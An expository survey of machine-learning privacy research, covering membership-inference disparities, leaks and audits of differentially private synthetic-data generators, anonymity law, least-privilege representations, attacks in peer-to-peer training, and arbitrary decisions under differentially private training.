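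The usual check for overfitting, which compares a model's average loss on training data and new data, can miss a privacy leak. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for everyone in the training data, but 0 for nine out of ten new people and 1 for the tenth. Both averages are 0.1, so the model appears not to overfit. Yet an attacker who sees a loss of 0.1 knows that the person was in the training data.

To look for real differences, Kulynych and colleagues trained each type of classifier 200 times on random halves of the Adult and Texas data. Their attacker guessed that a person was in the training data if the model's loss on that person's record was below the average training loss for their racial group. The table gives the attacker's overall advantage in percentage points and whether the groups differed at the 1% significance level.

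| Dataset | Classifier | Average advantage | Significant difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.09 | No |
| Adult | Neural network, 8 neurons | 0.41 | Yes |
| Adult | Neural network, 32 neurons | 1.14 | Yes |
| Texas | Logistic regression | 1.39 | No |
| Texas | Neural network, 8 neurons | 2.24 | No |
| Texas | Neural network, 32 neurons | 6.62 | Yes |

The average advantage was less than a third as large for the smallest neural network on Adult as for logistic regression on Texas, but only the network showed a significant difference between groups. A low average therefore doesn't show that a model protects everyone equally. On Adult, the differences mostly involved two small groups, recorded as "Asian-Pac-Islander" and "Other". The averages in the table are small in absolute terms, and a significant difference can still be small.

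Making a model treat groups alike does not reliably remove the difference in risk between them. Kulynych and colleagues proved that equalising the model's outputs across groups limits this difference only for attackers who use those outputs, and only if the equality also holds on new data. On the Texas data, a logistic regression model with this constraint showed a significant difference in risk between groups, although the model without it did not.

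Measuring these differences is error-prone. One earlier attack uses known membership to choose the loss threshold that best separates members from non-members. In a small group, some threshold will nearly always seem to work by chance. Kulynych and colleagues tested this attack on a model that had learned nothing from its training data, so the true advantage was zero. They still measured an advantage of about 4% for a group with 50 people in the full dataset. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their study used a method with the same kind of bias, which made its figures unreliable.

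They warn that companies could use averages for "privacy-washing", presenting a model as safe to share when it exposes a minority. A regulator who asks for separate figures for each group may still not get a clear answer, because with only a few dozen records from a group, an unbiased test may miss a real difference and a biased one may show a difference that doesn't exist.

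## Does differential privacy make synthetic data safe to publish?

Differential privacy should protect even the most unusual patient, because it limits how much any one record can change the output. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators designed to provide it, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, and found that the available programs for both did not. After they repaired part of the code, most outliers were better protected, but the synthetic data was much less accurate than the original. A group of researchers in Canada disputes their findings on both privacy and accuracy.

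### How PrivBayes and PATE-GAN add noise

PrivBayes is a private version of BayNet, the generator that learns which fields depend on one another. It adds randomness in two places. First, it picks which fields to link by a random draw, with odds that rise exponentially with the strength of the relationship. It usually picks strong links, but one person's record can shift the odds only slightly. It then counts how often values occur together and adds Laplace noise to the counts, as the hospital did with its number of diabetes patients.

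PATE-GAN, like CTGAN, trains a generator to fool a model that tries to recognise artificial records. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes how it keeps that model away from the real data. The program splits the real records into separate groups and trains one "teacher" on each. The teachers vote on whether each generated record looks real, and the program adds noise to the vote count. A "student" model learns only from these noisy results, and the generator learns to fool the student. Each patient belongs to a single group, so if 70 of 100 teachers call a record fake, changing one patient's data can move that count only to 69 or 71. Every vote still reveals a little, so the program has to track the total privacy loss and stop at the agreed ε.

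Both methods add noise while training the generator. The data holder can then produce any number of synthetic datasets without weakening the privacy guarantee, because anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the same protection as long as the computation doesn't use the real records again.

### The promise and the leak

The guarantee sets a limit on what an attacker can achieve in the membership game. Let p be the chance that the attacker guesses "in" when the target is in the data, and q the chance of the same guess when somebody else has taken the target's place. The two datasets differ in one record, so the definition of differential privacy gives p ≤ e^ε · q. The attacker's advantage is therefore

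p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1) · q ≤ e^ε − 1,

because q cannot exceed 1. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105, which means that the privacy gain should be at least about 0.89.

This bound exceeds 1 when ε is above 0.69, which makes it useless there. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the guess "out" as well gives a tighter bound, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 but almost 1 at ε = 10.

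Stadler and colleagues ran both generators at ε = 0.1 and attacked the five Texas outliers using the histogram features. Two of the five had gains below 0.1, far under the guaranteed 0.89, because both generators read metadata from the private records. They need the range of each numerical field and the possible values of each categorical one before they start, and reading these from the records saves users from having to supply them.

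Suppose the largest hospital bill is $2 million with the target in the data and $400,000 without. The program sets its range to match, so synthetic patients with bills above $400,000 appear only when the target is present. The noise in the counts doesn't hide this, because the program adds no noise to the range. A rare category reveals a person's presence in the same way.

Stadler and colleagues changed both programs to take the metadata as a separate input. For the Texas data, they took the categories from the public documentation and estimated the ranges from another year's records. They had no such source for the Adult data, so they estimated the metadata from the dataset itself and widened the ranges to hide the outliers' exact values. This fix is weaker because it still uses the private records. With the new code, most outliers' gains met the bound, but a few still fell below it. Stadler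 and colleagues suspected that there were more bugs, or that the records used for the metadata resembled those used for training.

Few hospitals could use this fix. They often want to share a dataset because nothing else like it exists, and then they have no second dataset to take the ranges from.

### Synthetic data against sanitisation

Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with an older approach, sanitisation, using a procedure based on one described by NHS England. The procedure merges categories, makes times and places less precise, deletes rows with rare categories and caps each number at the 95th percentile. It also enforces k-anonymity with k = 10, meaning that at least ten remaining records share each combination of demographic details.

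Sanitisation tended to protect a patient either very well or hardly at all. In the membership game, two of the five Texas outliers had gains of at least 0.8 against every attack, because sanitisation was likely to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. BayNet, which has no formal guarantee, raised each of these three patients' lowest gain to at least 0.48. With PrivBayes, one patient's gain was 0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.97 at ε = 1. But one patient whom sanitisation had protected perfectly against the correlation attack had less protection from synthetic data, with a gain of 0.62 under BayNet and 0.91 under PrivBayes at ε = 10.

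Synthetic data also protected patients better than sanitisation when the attacker tried to infer their length of stay. PrivBayes, like BayNet, gave all five patients nearly the maximum privacy gain, while sanitisation gave three of them a gain of 0.2 or less. For race, neither approach had a clear lead. Even PrivBayes at ε = 0.1 did not guarantee a high gain, though for at least one patient the raw data had given the attacker little advantage.

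Training on sanitised data produced a more accurate classifier than training on synthetic data. A classifier trained on 1,000 raw records predicted a patient's risk of death, in five classes, with 72.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 70.5% with sanitised data, 68.0% with synthetic data from BayNet and 62.0% with synthetic data from PrivBayes at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, accuracy rose to 68.4% for PrivBayes, compared with 74.2% for the raw data.

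Simple averages were distorted far more. The mean accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the raw samples but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's synthetic files. Metadata is again the likely reason. BayNet sorted each numerical field into 25 ranges. If the declared maximum were $10 million, the lowest range would run from $0 to $400,000, and a generator that picked amounts evenly from that range would replace a typical charge of $10,000 with an average of $200,000.

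Reading the ranges from the private records cut BayNet's error from about $215,000 to $9,000, and PrivBayes's error at ε = 10 from $621,000 to $34,000. But it also made the data leak again, with three of the five outliers having gains of 0.35 or less at every value of ε. A program can instead use part of its privacy budget to make noisy estimates of the ranges, as one of the later PATE-GAN programs does, but that leaves less of the budget for everything else.

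The last test measured how much one outlier's record affects predictions for similar patients. In the raw data, one outlier's record improved accuracy for a similar patient by 19 percentage points, and sanitisation preserved this benefit. PrivBayes at ε = 1 reduced the benefit to 2 points while raising the outlier's privacy gain from below 0.3 to at least 0.77. The synthetic data also removed most of the harm from another outlier, whose record had worsened predictions by at least 30 points for four of the five test patients.

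Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional sanitisation. They base this on a comparison in which sanitised data was more accurate but synthetic data hid most of the outliers better. Sanitisation still left three of the five patients exposed, so the results do not make it the better choice for a hospital. The comparison also used only one sanitisation setting, one prediction task and a few summary statistics, mostly on one dataset.

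Their argument is strongest for uses such as fraud detection, where analysts look for unusual records. Differential privacy at a small ε has to suppress any signal that comes from a single person, but it could still preserve a pattern that many unusual people share.

### The 2024 rebuttal

In *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) argue that the membership game made the attacker's task too easy. They say the random samples of 1,000 records contained nobody comparable to the target, so an attacker could win by noticing that a synthetic file was based on some extreme patient, without knowing which one. They repeated the test with BayNet and added a different outlier to each dataset that lacked the target. The attacker often mistook the substitute for the target, and the privacy gain rose markedly.

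This is a fair limit on the original result. If a hospital has several patients with bills near $2 million, each can plausibly deny being the one in the data. But if such patients are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 usually contains none, an attacker who detects one has good reason to suspect that it is the target. Sarmin and colleagues acknowledge that inserting an outlier every time is not realistic either.

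They also deny that the low gains revealed a breach of differential privacy. The bound comes from a 2018 proof by Yeom and colleagues, which assumes that people inside and outside the data come from the same distribution. But in the game, every dataset with the target contained an extreme record, and the others did not.

This objection is mistaken. Yeom and colleagues needed the assumption because the attacker in their game faces a target drawn at random. When the target is fixed, the bound follows directly from the definition of differential privacy, which covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, however extreme that record is. The noise is supposed to hide even a record that shifts the average or stretches the range. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, also stress that the guarantee holds for the worst possible pair of datasets.

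Sarmin and colleagues have a stronger argument about the comparison with sanitisation. Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before sanitising the data but not before generating synthetic data, although NHS England had recommended this kind of preparation for synthetic data too. Sarmin and colleagues capped the values for every method and tried several settings for each method. They also added TabDDPM, which learns to turn random noise into records. The table shows some of their results on the Texas data.

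| Method | Similarity to original | Prediction accuracy | Attacker's advantage | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation, k = 10 | 0.95 | 65% | 0.78 | 3 of 5 |
| BayNet, 10 ranges | 0.97 | 72% | 0.70 | 0 of 5 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 0.1 | 0.60 | 23% | 0.75 | 0 of 5 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.82 | 65% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 0.1 | 0.71 | 51% | 0.52 | 0 of 5 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 10 | 0.88 | 63% | 0.67 | 0 of 5 |
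| TabDDPM, 500 steps | 0.71 | 63% | 0.50 | 0 of 5 |

Similarity compares the distribution of each field, and 1 means identical. The last column shows how many outliers the attacker could detect with at least 60% precision in the revised membership game.

BayNet beat sanitisation on every measure, and also offered the better trade-off on the Adult data and a set of credit card records when k was at least 10. Sarmin and colleagues conclude that some generators do better than this form of sanitisation and others do not. This is a counterexample to the broad claim of 2022. They also found sanitisation less predictable than Stadler and colleagues had suggested. On the Adult and credit card data, k = 5 protected people better than k = 10.

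The comparison also has problems. Capping protects the patient with the $2 million bill by replacing that amount with a lower one, so the results are of little use for judging data meant for studying such patients. The attack behind the "advantage" column targets a classifier trained on the published data, not the published data itself. With sanitised data, the attacker looks for records the classifier trained on directly, which is easier than looking for the real records behind synthetic ones.

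The table also gives an attacker advantage of 0.75 for PrivBayes at ε = 0.1, which is difficult to accept. A classifier trained on differentially private data inherits the guarantee, so no attacker's advantage should exceed 0.105. The dispute about distributions cannot explain the gap, because Sarmin and colleagues say they drew members and non-members from the same population in this test. Either the PrivBayes implementation leaked more than its guarantee allows, or the attack measured something other than membership.

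### What later audits found

An audit can tell whether a program delivers the ε it promises. The auditor runs the program many times with and without a target record and counts how often an attacker confuses the two cases. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the program's ε must be at least

max { ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α) }.

If δ is negligible and an attacker is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, ε must be at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A program that promised ε = 1 would therefore fail the audit. Auditors use cautious upper estimates of α and β so that a program is unlikely to fail by chance alone.

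Annamalai and colleagues audited six programs for three private generators. Four of the programs, including two versions of PrivBayes, read metadata from the private records. This supports the 2022 diagnosis and is hard to reconcile with the rebuttal's explanation. They also found a new violation in a program from a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

Their results also show that a weak attack can easily miss a leak. For a generator called MST with a promised ε of 4, an attack that used only the synthetic data produced an ε estimate of 0. An attack that could also inspect the trained model, run on a dataset designed to expose the worst case, produced an estimate of 3.10. A hospital that tests its synthetic files with the first kind of attack could therefore conclude that nothing leaks, even though the generator leaks most of what its promised ε allows.

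PATE-GAN fared worse in an audit by Ganev and colleagues. All six versions they tested, including three by members of the team that invented it, leaked more than their stated ε of 1 allowed. They leaked both with an artificial worst-case dataset and with a real record from a cervical cancer dataset, although the attacker saw only synthetic data. The audit found 19 privacy violations.

The inventors' first public version of the code, which Stadler and colleagues had tested, had no teacher models. A single model had access to all the records, and the code did not track cumulative privacy loss. Fixing the metadata could not have made this code differentially private, which may explain why some of the gains stayed below the bound.

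Sarmin and colleagues used the PATE-GAN version in synthcity, a popular software library. In that version, every teacher ended up being trained on all the data, and an indexing error made the program underestimate ε. The program therefore did not provide the privacy levels stated for the PATE-GAN results in the rebuttal.

Two other versions split the data correctly and overestimated their privacy loss, but they also leaked. Ganev and colleagues think the cause may be differences between PATE-GAN and the earlier method it builds on. Bogdan Kulynych, the former SPRING researcher, pointed out these differences to them. If the differences are the cause, careful programming alone will not fix PATE-GAN.

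None of the six versions matched the accuracy reported in the original PATE-GAN paper. Their scores, measured from the level of random guessing, were on average 25% to 77% lower. The first version came within about 3% when Ganev and colleagues gave it the exact number of training records in each class, which is private information. They reported the violations to the developers in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them.

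### Judging the model as well as the file

An audit can examine the generator or only the data it produces, a distinction that *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) also draws. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) that any claim of anonymity has to cover the generator. Vendors used to produce one synthetic file and discard the model. Many now let customers query the model, request particular kinds of records and generate as many files as they want. The attacker in the 2022 study sees only one file, so it is too weak to represent what these customers could do, and testing one file reveals little about the next.

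Ganev and De Cristofaro take three risks that European regulators associate with poor anonymisation and match each with an attack:

- Singling out means isolating one person in the data. An attacker can look for it by checking whether the model behaves differently with and without that person's record.
- Linkability means connecting separate pieces of information about a person. They test it with membership inference.
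- Inference means deducing an unknown detail about a person. They test it with attribute inference.

A successful attack is evidence that the risk remains, but a failed one does not prove that the data is anonymous.

They conclude that synthetic data without further protection is not anonymous and that similarity tests do not make it anonymous. They think differential privacy can reduce all three risks enough if developers apply it correctly. The strength of the protection depends heavily on ε. They report that real deployments usually use values between 1 and 20 and that researchers and regulators have not agreed on a safe value. In the upper half of that range, the guarantee still allows an attacker to be almost certain. Ganev also works for SAS, a software company, and previously worked for Hazy, which sells synthetic data. The audits he co-wrote nevertheless criticise Hazy's version of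 PrivBayes.

### The legal test of anonymity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that also has a separate UK version, does not exempt data just because it is synthetic. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the law applies if somebody could identify a living person from the data, directly or indirectly. Otherwise, the data is anonymous and the law does not apply. The risk of identification is judged by the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology, and it does not have to be zero. Training a generator on patients' records counts as processing personal data, so the hospital has to comply with the law at that stage even if the result is anonymous.

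The three risks come from the Article 29 Working Party, a former advisory body of European data protection authorities. In an opinion on AI models, its successor, the European Data Protection Board, asks assessors to consider direct access to the model and current attacks, including membership inference. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that the opinion does not specify which attacks to run or what background knowledge to give the attacker.

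The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person with suitable resources, could identify someone. It suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers, and the UK's financial regulator warns against relying on similarity scores alone. The results for the Texas outliers contradict the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's claim that attacks on synthetic data are "virtually impossible".

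Regulators have shown interest in synthetic data, but according to Ganev and De Cristofaro, they have not issued specific guidance on it and there is no established standard for compliance. A low privacy gain therefore does not settle the legal question. A regulator would have to decide whether anyone is reasonably likely to know as much as the attacker in the 2022 study. The Article 29 Working Party advised data holders to reassess such risks regularly as technology improves, but a hospital that finds a new risk cannot recall a file that others have already downloaded.

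## Do other privacy promises of machine learning hold up?

Some privacy technologies let people use machine learning without handing over their raw data. A phone can turn a photo into a list of numbers and send only the list, or several people can train a model together and exchange only their versions of it. SPRING researchers tested one technology of each kind. Least-privilege learning tries to produce numbers that are useful for a single task and reveal nothing else. Peer-to-peer training removes the central server that could spy on the participants. They found that neither does what its proponents claimed, although the first result relies on a very broad definition of a leak, and other researchers dispute the second.

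### The least-privilege principle

A face-verification service only needs to recognise its user, but a photo also shows the user's gender and skin colour. To hide these, the user's phone can run part of a neural network and send the service only the output, called a representation. This alone does not hide them reliably. Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that the features a network had learned for classifying gender also revealed a person's race.

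Several researchers therefore proposed training networks to follow the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder introduced it in 1975 as a rule for secure computer systems, in which every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In a computer system, a privilege is a specific action, such as reading a file, but it was unclear what a privilege would be in a list of numbers. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines a privilege as the ability to learn the value of one attribute.

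Let X be the photo, Y the label that the service should predict and Z the representation. A service that does its job learns Y, along with anything that Y gives away. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. In their face images, the label "attractive" is negatively correlated with "male", so an app that only rates attractiveness also learns something about gender. No representation can prevent that, so their definition limits only what Z adds. A representation satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

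P(guess S from Z and Y) ≤ 2^γ · P(guess S from Y alone),

where the attacker makes the best possible guess in both cases. At γ = 0 the representation reveals nothing beyond the label, and at γ = 1 it can at most double the attacker's success rate.

They measure usefulness on the same scale. If always guessing the most common label is right 50% of the time and a prediction from Z is right 90%, accuracy improves by a factor of 1.8, and the utility is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. They prove that utility can never exceed γ, provided that every photo has some chance of having every label. So however much a representation helps with its task, it helps an attacker guess some other attribute at least as much.

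The condition about labels holds when people disagree about the label, for example whether a face looks attractive, or when annotators make mistakes. If the photo fully determines the label, the phone can compute the label and send only that, which meets the definition with γ = 0.

### A smile detector

Suppose that half the photos in a dataset show a smile. Ten annotators each label a random tenth of the photos. Nine of them are always right, and one is always wrong. A phone sends one bit that correctly indicates whether the face is smiling. The bit matches the label 90% of the time, which is 1.8 times the 50% expected from guessing.

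Suppose an attacker wants to know who labelled a photo. From the label alone, the attacker has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. With the bit as well, the attacker knows it was the tenth annotator if the label and the bit differ, and has nine candidates left if they match. The chance of guessing correctly is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 20%. The bit doubles the attacker's chance, which is more than the factor of 1.8 by which it helped with the task.

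The general proof has two steps. The label can influence the representation only through the photo, so Z cannot reveal more about Y than it reveals about X. The most that Z can help anyone guess about X is

log₂ Σ max P(z | x),

where the sum runs over all values z of the representation and the maximum over all photos x. For the smile detector this is log₂(1 + 1) = 1, a factor of 2. An attacker who already knows the label needs to consider only photos that could carry it. But if every photo could carry every label, that excludes nothing. The maximum stays the same, and the representation reveals as much as it would to somebody who did not know the label.

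The proof shows that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may not be one that anybody cares about. In this example, few people would mind if a service found out who labelled their photo. The bit is far less helpful for attributes that depend on the photo alone, such as whether the person wears glasses. It can improve the attacker's guesses about those by a factor of at most 1.11, because a label that is right 90% of the time already reveals most of what the bit reveals.

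### Tests on faces and patients

The experiments are more worrying because they involve attributes people do care about. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face images and 12 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then trained an attacker to infer another from the true label and the representation in the network's last hidden layer. For every task, the leakage about at least one other attribute exceeded the model's utility. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

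They then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This reduced the leak, but in every case another attribute still leaked by more than the model's utility, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. When they tested a different hiding technique on census records, with predicting income as the task, two of the four sensitive attributes still leaked by more than the utility. The results were similar for Texas hospital records and for a second image network.

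A leak can be larger than the utility and still be small. If 90% of faces have the same label, even a perfect model improves on guessing by a factor of only 1.11, and a modest leak can exceed that. A hidden layer also contains much more information than the single bit in the smile example, so a phone that can compute the answer itself would reveal less by sending only the answer.

### What least privilege can still offer

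The theorem rules out a useful representation that reveals "nothing else" when labels are uncertain, but does not rule out hiding one attribute chosen in advance. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information a representation can keep while revealing nothing about a chosen concept, and gives a function for erasing that concept. The function requires knowing how the representations are distributed, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a definition covering only attributes an attacker could efficiently identify might allow a better trade-off.

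Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation with local differential privacy, in which each phone adds noise before sending anything, also satisfies their least-privilege principle, and that the same upper bound on utility applies to both. They conclude that least-privilege learning cannot offer a better trade-off, although some researchers had hoped it would lose less accuracy. But two methods with the same upper bound need not come equally close to it. The smile detector's exact bit satisfies the principle with γ = 1, whereas local differential privacy would require the phone to sometimes send the wrong bit at any finite ε.

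A newer use of the term concerns what a model can do rather than what its representations reveal. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose language models that use only part of their computation for each request, so that a user who needs little gets a weaker model. The researchers approximate each large table of weights as the product of two smaller ones and switch off some of the components. The method is meant to keep dangerous knowledge from users, and the theorem about representations doesn't apply to it.

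### Training without a server

Stadler and colleagues found the same kind of leak in the updates people send while training a shared model. In federated learning, a server sends everyone the current model, each participant improves it using their own data, and the server averages the results. Participants keep their data, but the server sees every update. Peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised learning, has no server. Its proponents said this would save bandwidth, let people choose whom they communicate with and improve privacy.

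In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso tested the third claim on D-PSGD, a standard protocol. All participants start with the same model and repeat three steps. They train their copy briefly on their own data, send the result to their neighbours in the network, and replace their copy with the average of their own result and those they receive. Information spreads from neighbour to neighbour until all the copies agree.

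*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had already called it an important challenge to stop participants from reconstructing one another's data. Pasquini and colleagues explain why this danger from neighbours is hard to avoid.

One reason is that updates spread slowly. Suppose five people are connected in a chain. The second person's latest update has a weight of 1/2 in the first person's model. The fifth person's update must first pass through the three people in between, who each average three models. The first person then averages two, so the update arrives with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54. Until the copies agree, each person's model therefore mostly reflects their own data and that of people nearby. In federated learning, everyone's data has equal weight in the model that participants see.

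More connections would fix this but create another problem, because each participant sees the separate updates of all their neighbours, whereas a federated participant sees only the average. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and a victim has two neighbours, one of them the attacker. In one round, the victim sends 2, the attacker 4 and the other neighbour 6. If the attacker is also connected to that neighbour, the attacker knows all three values and can calculate their average, 4, which is where the victim starts the next round. When the victim then sends 3.7, the attacker knows that the victim's private data changed the parameter by −0.3.

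The attacker can do this for every parameter at once and then search for training data that would produce the same changes, a technique called gradient inversion. In one test, Pasquini and colleagues used it to reconstruct images from a batch of 16. A federated server could do equally well, but there is only one server, whereas any participant with enough connections can carry out this attack. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim's neighbours are, because they can find the group of earlier updates whose average best explains the victim's new one.

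### How much neighbours learned

For their main comparison, Pasquini and colleagues trained image classifiers in networks of 32 or 36 participants and ran membership inference attacks, which test whether a given image was in someone's training data. They compared peer-to-peer and federated learning at points where the models overfitted equally. Attacks by a neighbour in the peer-to-peer network were more successful than attacks by a participant in federated learning, even when the peer-to-peer models hardly overfitted. The difference disappeared once all the participants' copies of the model matched.

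Adding connections reduced this risk, but it grew in tests with 64 and 128 participants when each one had no more neighbours than before. The attacker could often do better by subtracting the average of the other neighbours' updates from the victim's, which isolates the influence of the victim's data. This worked best when the copies were close to agreement but not yet there.

An attacker who sends false updates can do more damage. Suppose the victim's own result is 2, the honest neighbour sends 6 and the attacker wants the victim's parameter to be 1. The attacker sends −5, and the average of 2, 6 and −5 is 1. This gives the attacker full control of the victim's model, which they can make memorise the victim's images and reveal them in the next update. Full control requires seeing the other updates first, but an attacker in one test who used the previous round's updates instead still controlled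 at least 98.7% of the victim's model.

These results show that removing the server is not enough to improve privacy, but not that federated learning is safer for everyone. Someone who distrusts the server but knows and trusts all their neighbours may be better off without a server. Pasquini and colleagues accept that trust can make peer-to-peer training secure, but point out that the usual protocols let strangers connect to anyone.

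### Can better protocols close the gap?

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal the sum of the updates without revealing any individual one. With secure aggregation and everyone connected to everyone else, peer-to-peer training protects people from passive participants as well as federated learning does. But with 36 people, that takes 1,260 messages per round, compared with 72 through a server and 144 if each person has four neighbours. The cryptography adds further overhead.

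Even then, two colluding participants can defeat the protection. If one receives a sum that includes the victim's update and the other receives the same sum without it, the difference is the update. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji et al., 2026) shows that attackers can also recover an update without such a pair. Suppose they see the sums a + b = 5, b + c = 7 and a + c = 6, where a, b and c are updates. No two of these sums differ by a single update, but together they give a = 2.

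The real problem is harder because the attackers don't know how each sum weights the updates. Yu and colleagues recast it as a known problem in cryptography and solved it with algorithms developed for code-breaking. In sparse networks, attackers who followed the protocol throughout recovered individual updates and used them to reconstruct training data. Yu and colleagues tested the attack on images, tables and text. It requires exact sums, so these results do not show that sums with added noise are equally exposed.

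The most direct rebuttal of the EPFL study is *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024). It proves that peer-to-peer training leaks no more than the centralised kind if participants use distributed optimisation, a family of methods for solving a joint problem in separate parts. In its tests, the two leaked about equally with simple models, and peer-to-peer training leaked less with deep neural networks. The proof covers eavesdroppers and participants who follow the rules, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who breaks them, such as the one who sends −5.

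*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) also finds that peer-to-peer training generally leaks less in practice. Part of its evidence is a comparison of upper limits on leakage, which does not by itself prove that one method leaks less than the other, but its attacks supported the same conclusion. These two studies weaken the broad claim that peer-to-peer training can never be more private, without refuting the specific attacks on D-PSGD.

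Other researchers have tried to make the protocols safer. In *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) designed a peer-to-peer scheme for settings where participants may not follow the protocol. Differential privacy is another option, but without a trusted server each participant must add their own noise, which reduces accuracy more than adding noise once to the total.

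Earlier calculations overstated how much privacy participants lose, so participants added more noise than they needed. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) provides tighter estimates and introduces MAFALDA-SGD, a training method that outperforms earlier private methods. According to *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (2025), these estimates are still somewhat too high, so participants may be adding more noise than they need.

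## Does private training make decisions about individuals arbitrary?

A bank that trains a credit model with differential privacy adds random noise to hide whether any one person's record was in the training data. The noise usually reduces accuracy, and it can also affect who gets a loan. If the bank retrained the model on the same records with the same privacy setting (ε) but fresh noise, some applicants would get the opposite decision. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues measured this effect in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) and found that it grows as the privacy guarantee becomes stricter and affects some people far more than others.

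### How to measure disagreement

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Suppose that each newly trained model approves a certain applicant with probability p. Two models trained independently give different answers if one approves and the other refuses, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than 0.5, so Kulynych and colleagues double it to get a scale from 0 to 1:

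disagreement = 4p(1 − p).

If 70 of 100 equally private models approve an applicant, two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The disagreement measure is twice this probability, or 0.84. If 50 models approve, the measure is 1 and the decision is a coin toss. If 99 approve, it is only about 0.04. It is also 0.84 if just 30 approve, because it measures how much the decision depends on chance, not which decision is right.

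An auditor can estimate p by training m models and counting the approvals. The formula then gives slightly too low a value on average, which multiplying by m/(m − 1) corrects. In the example this raises 0.84 to 0.85. Kulynych and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the error is no more than

1/(m − 1) + 4 · m/(m − 1) · t(1 + t), where t = √(ln(2/ρ)/(2m)).

With 5,000 models, the error is at most 0.08 with 95% probability. To cover k people at once, the auditor replaces 2/ρ with 2k/ρ. Because this term is inside a logarithm, the number of models needed grows slowly with k. Keeping the error below 0.08 takes about 4,800 models for one person, 14,000 for a thousand people and 23,000 for a million. Training that many models is feasible for a small logistic regression model but not for a large neural network.

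### Three ways to add the noise

In output perturbation, the bank trains a model normally and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where C is the furthest that one person's record can move the parameters. For a logistic regression model with weights w, Kulynych and colleagues derive the exact share of private models that would approve an applicant with features x:

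p = Φ(w·x / (‖x‖σ)).

Here w·x is the applicant's score before the noise, ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of their features, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

An applicant with a score of 1 has 73% confidence in approval. With ‖x‖ = 1, C = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001, about 85% of the models approve this applicant at ε = 1, and the disagreement is 0.51. At ε = 0.5, the noise is twice as large, so only 70% approve and the disagreement is 0.84. At ε = 0.1, the disagreement is 0.99. An applicant with a score of 3 has a much lower disagreement of 0.23 at ε = 0.5.

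However, high confidence doesn't always protect an applicant from an arbitrary decision. If a second applicant's features are all twice as large as the first's, their score doubles and the original model's confidence rises to 88%. But the noise in their score doubles too, so the disagreement is the same for both applicants.

Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss before training starts, so the program finds the best parameters for a slightly distorted problem. DP-SGD, which Martin Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds noise throughout training and is the most widely used of the three methods. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, set out its steps:

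1. Draw a random batch of training records.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would change the loss on that record.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
4. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, to reduce the loss, and start again with a new batch.

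Suppose the length limit is 1 and two records have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), whose lengths are 5 and 0.5. The program shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.3), the sum becomes (0.4, 1.5) and the average (0.2, 0.75). However unusual a record is, it adds a vector of length at most 1 to the sum, and the noise helps to hide that contribution. A separate calculation tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

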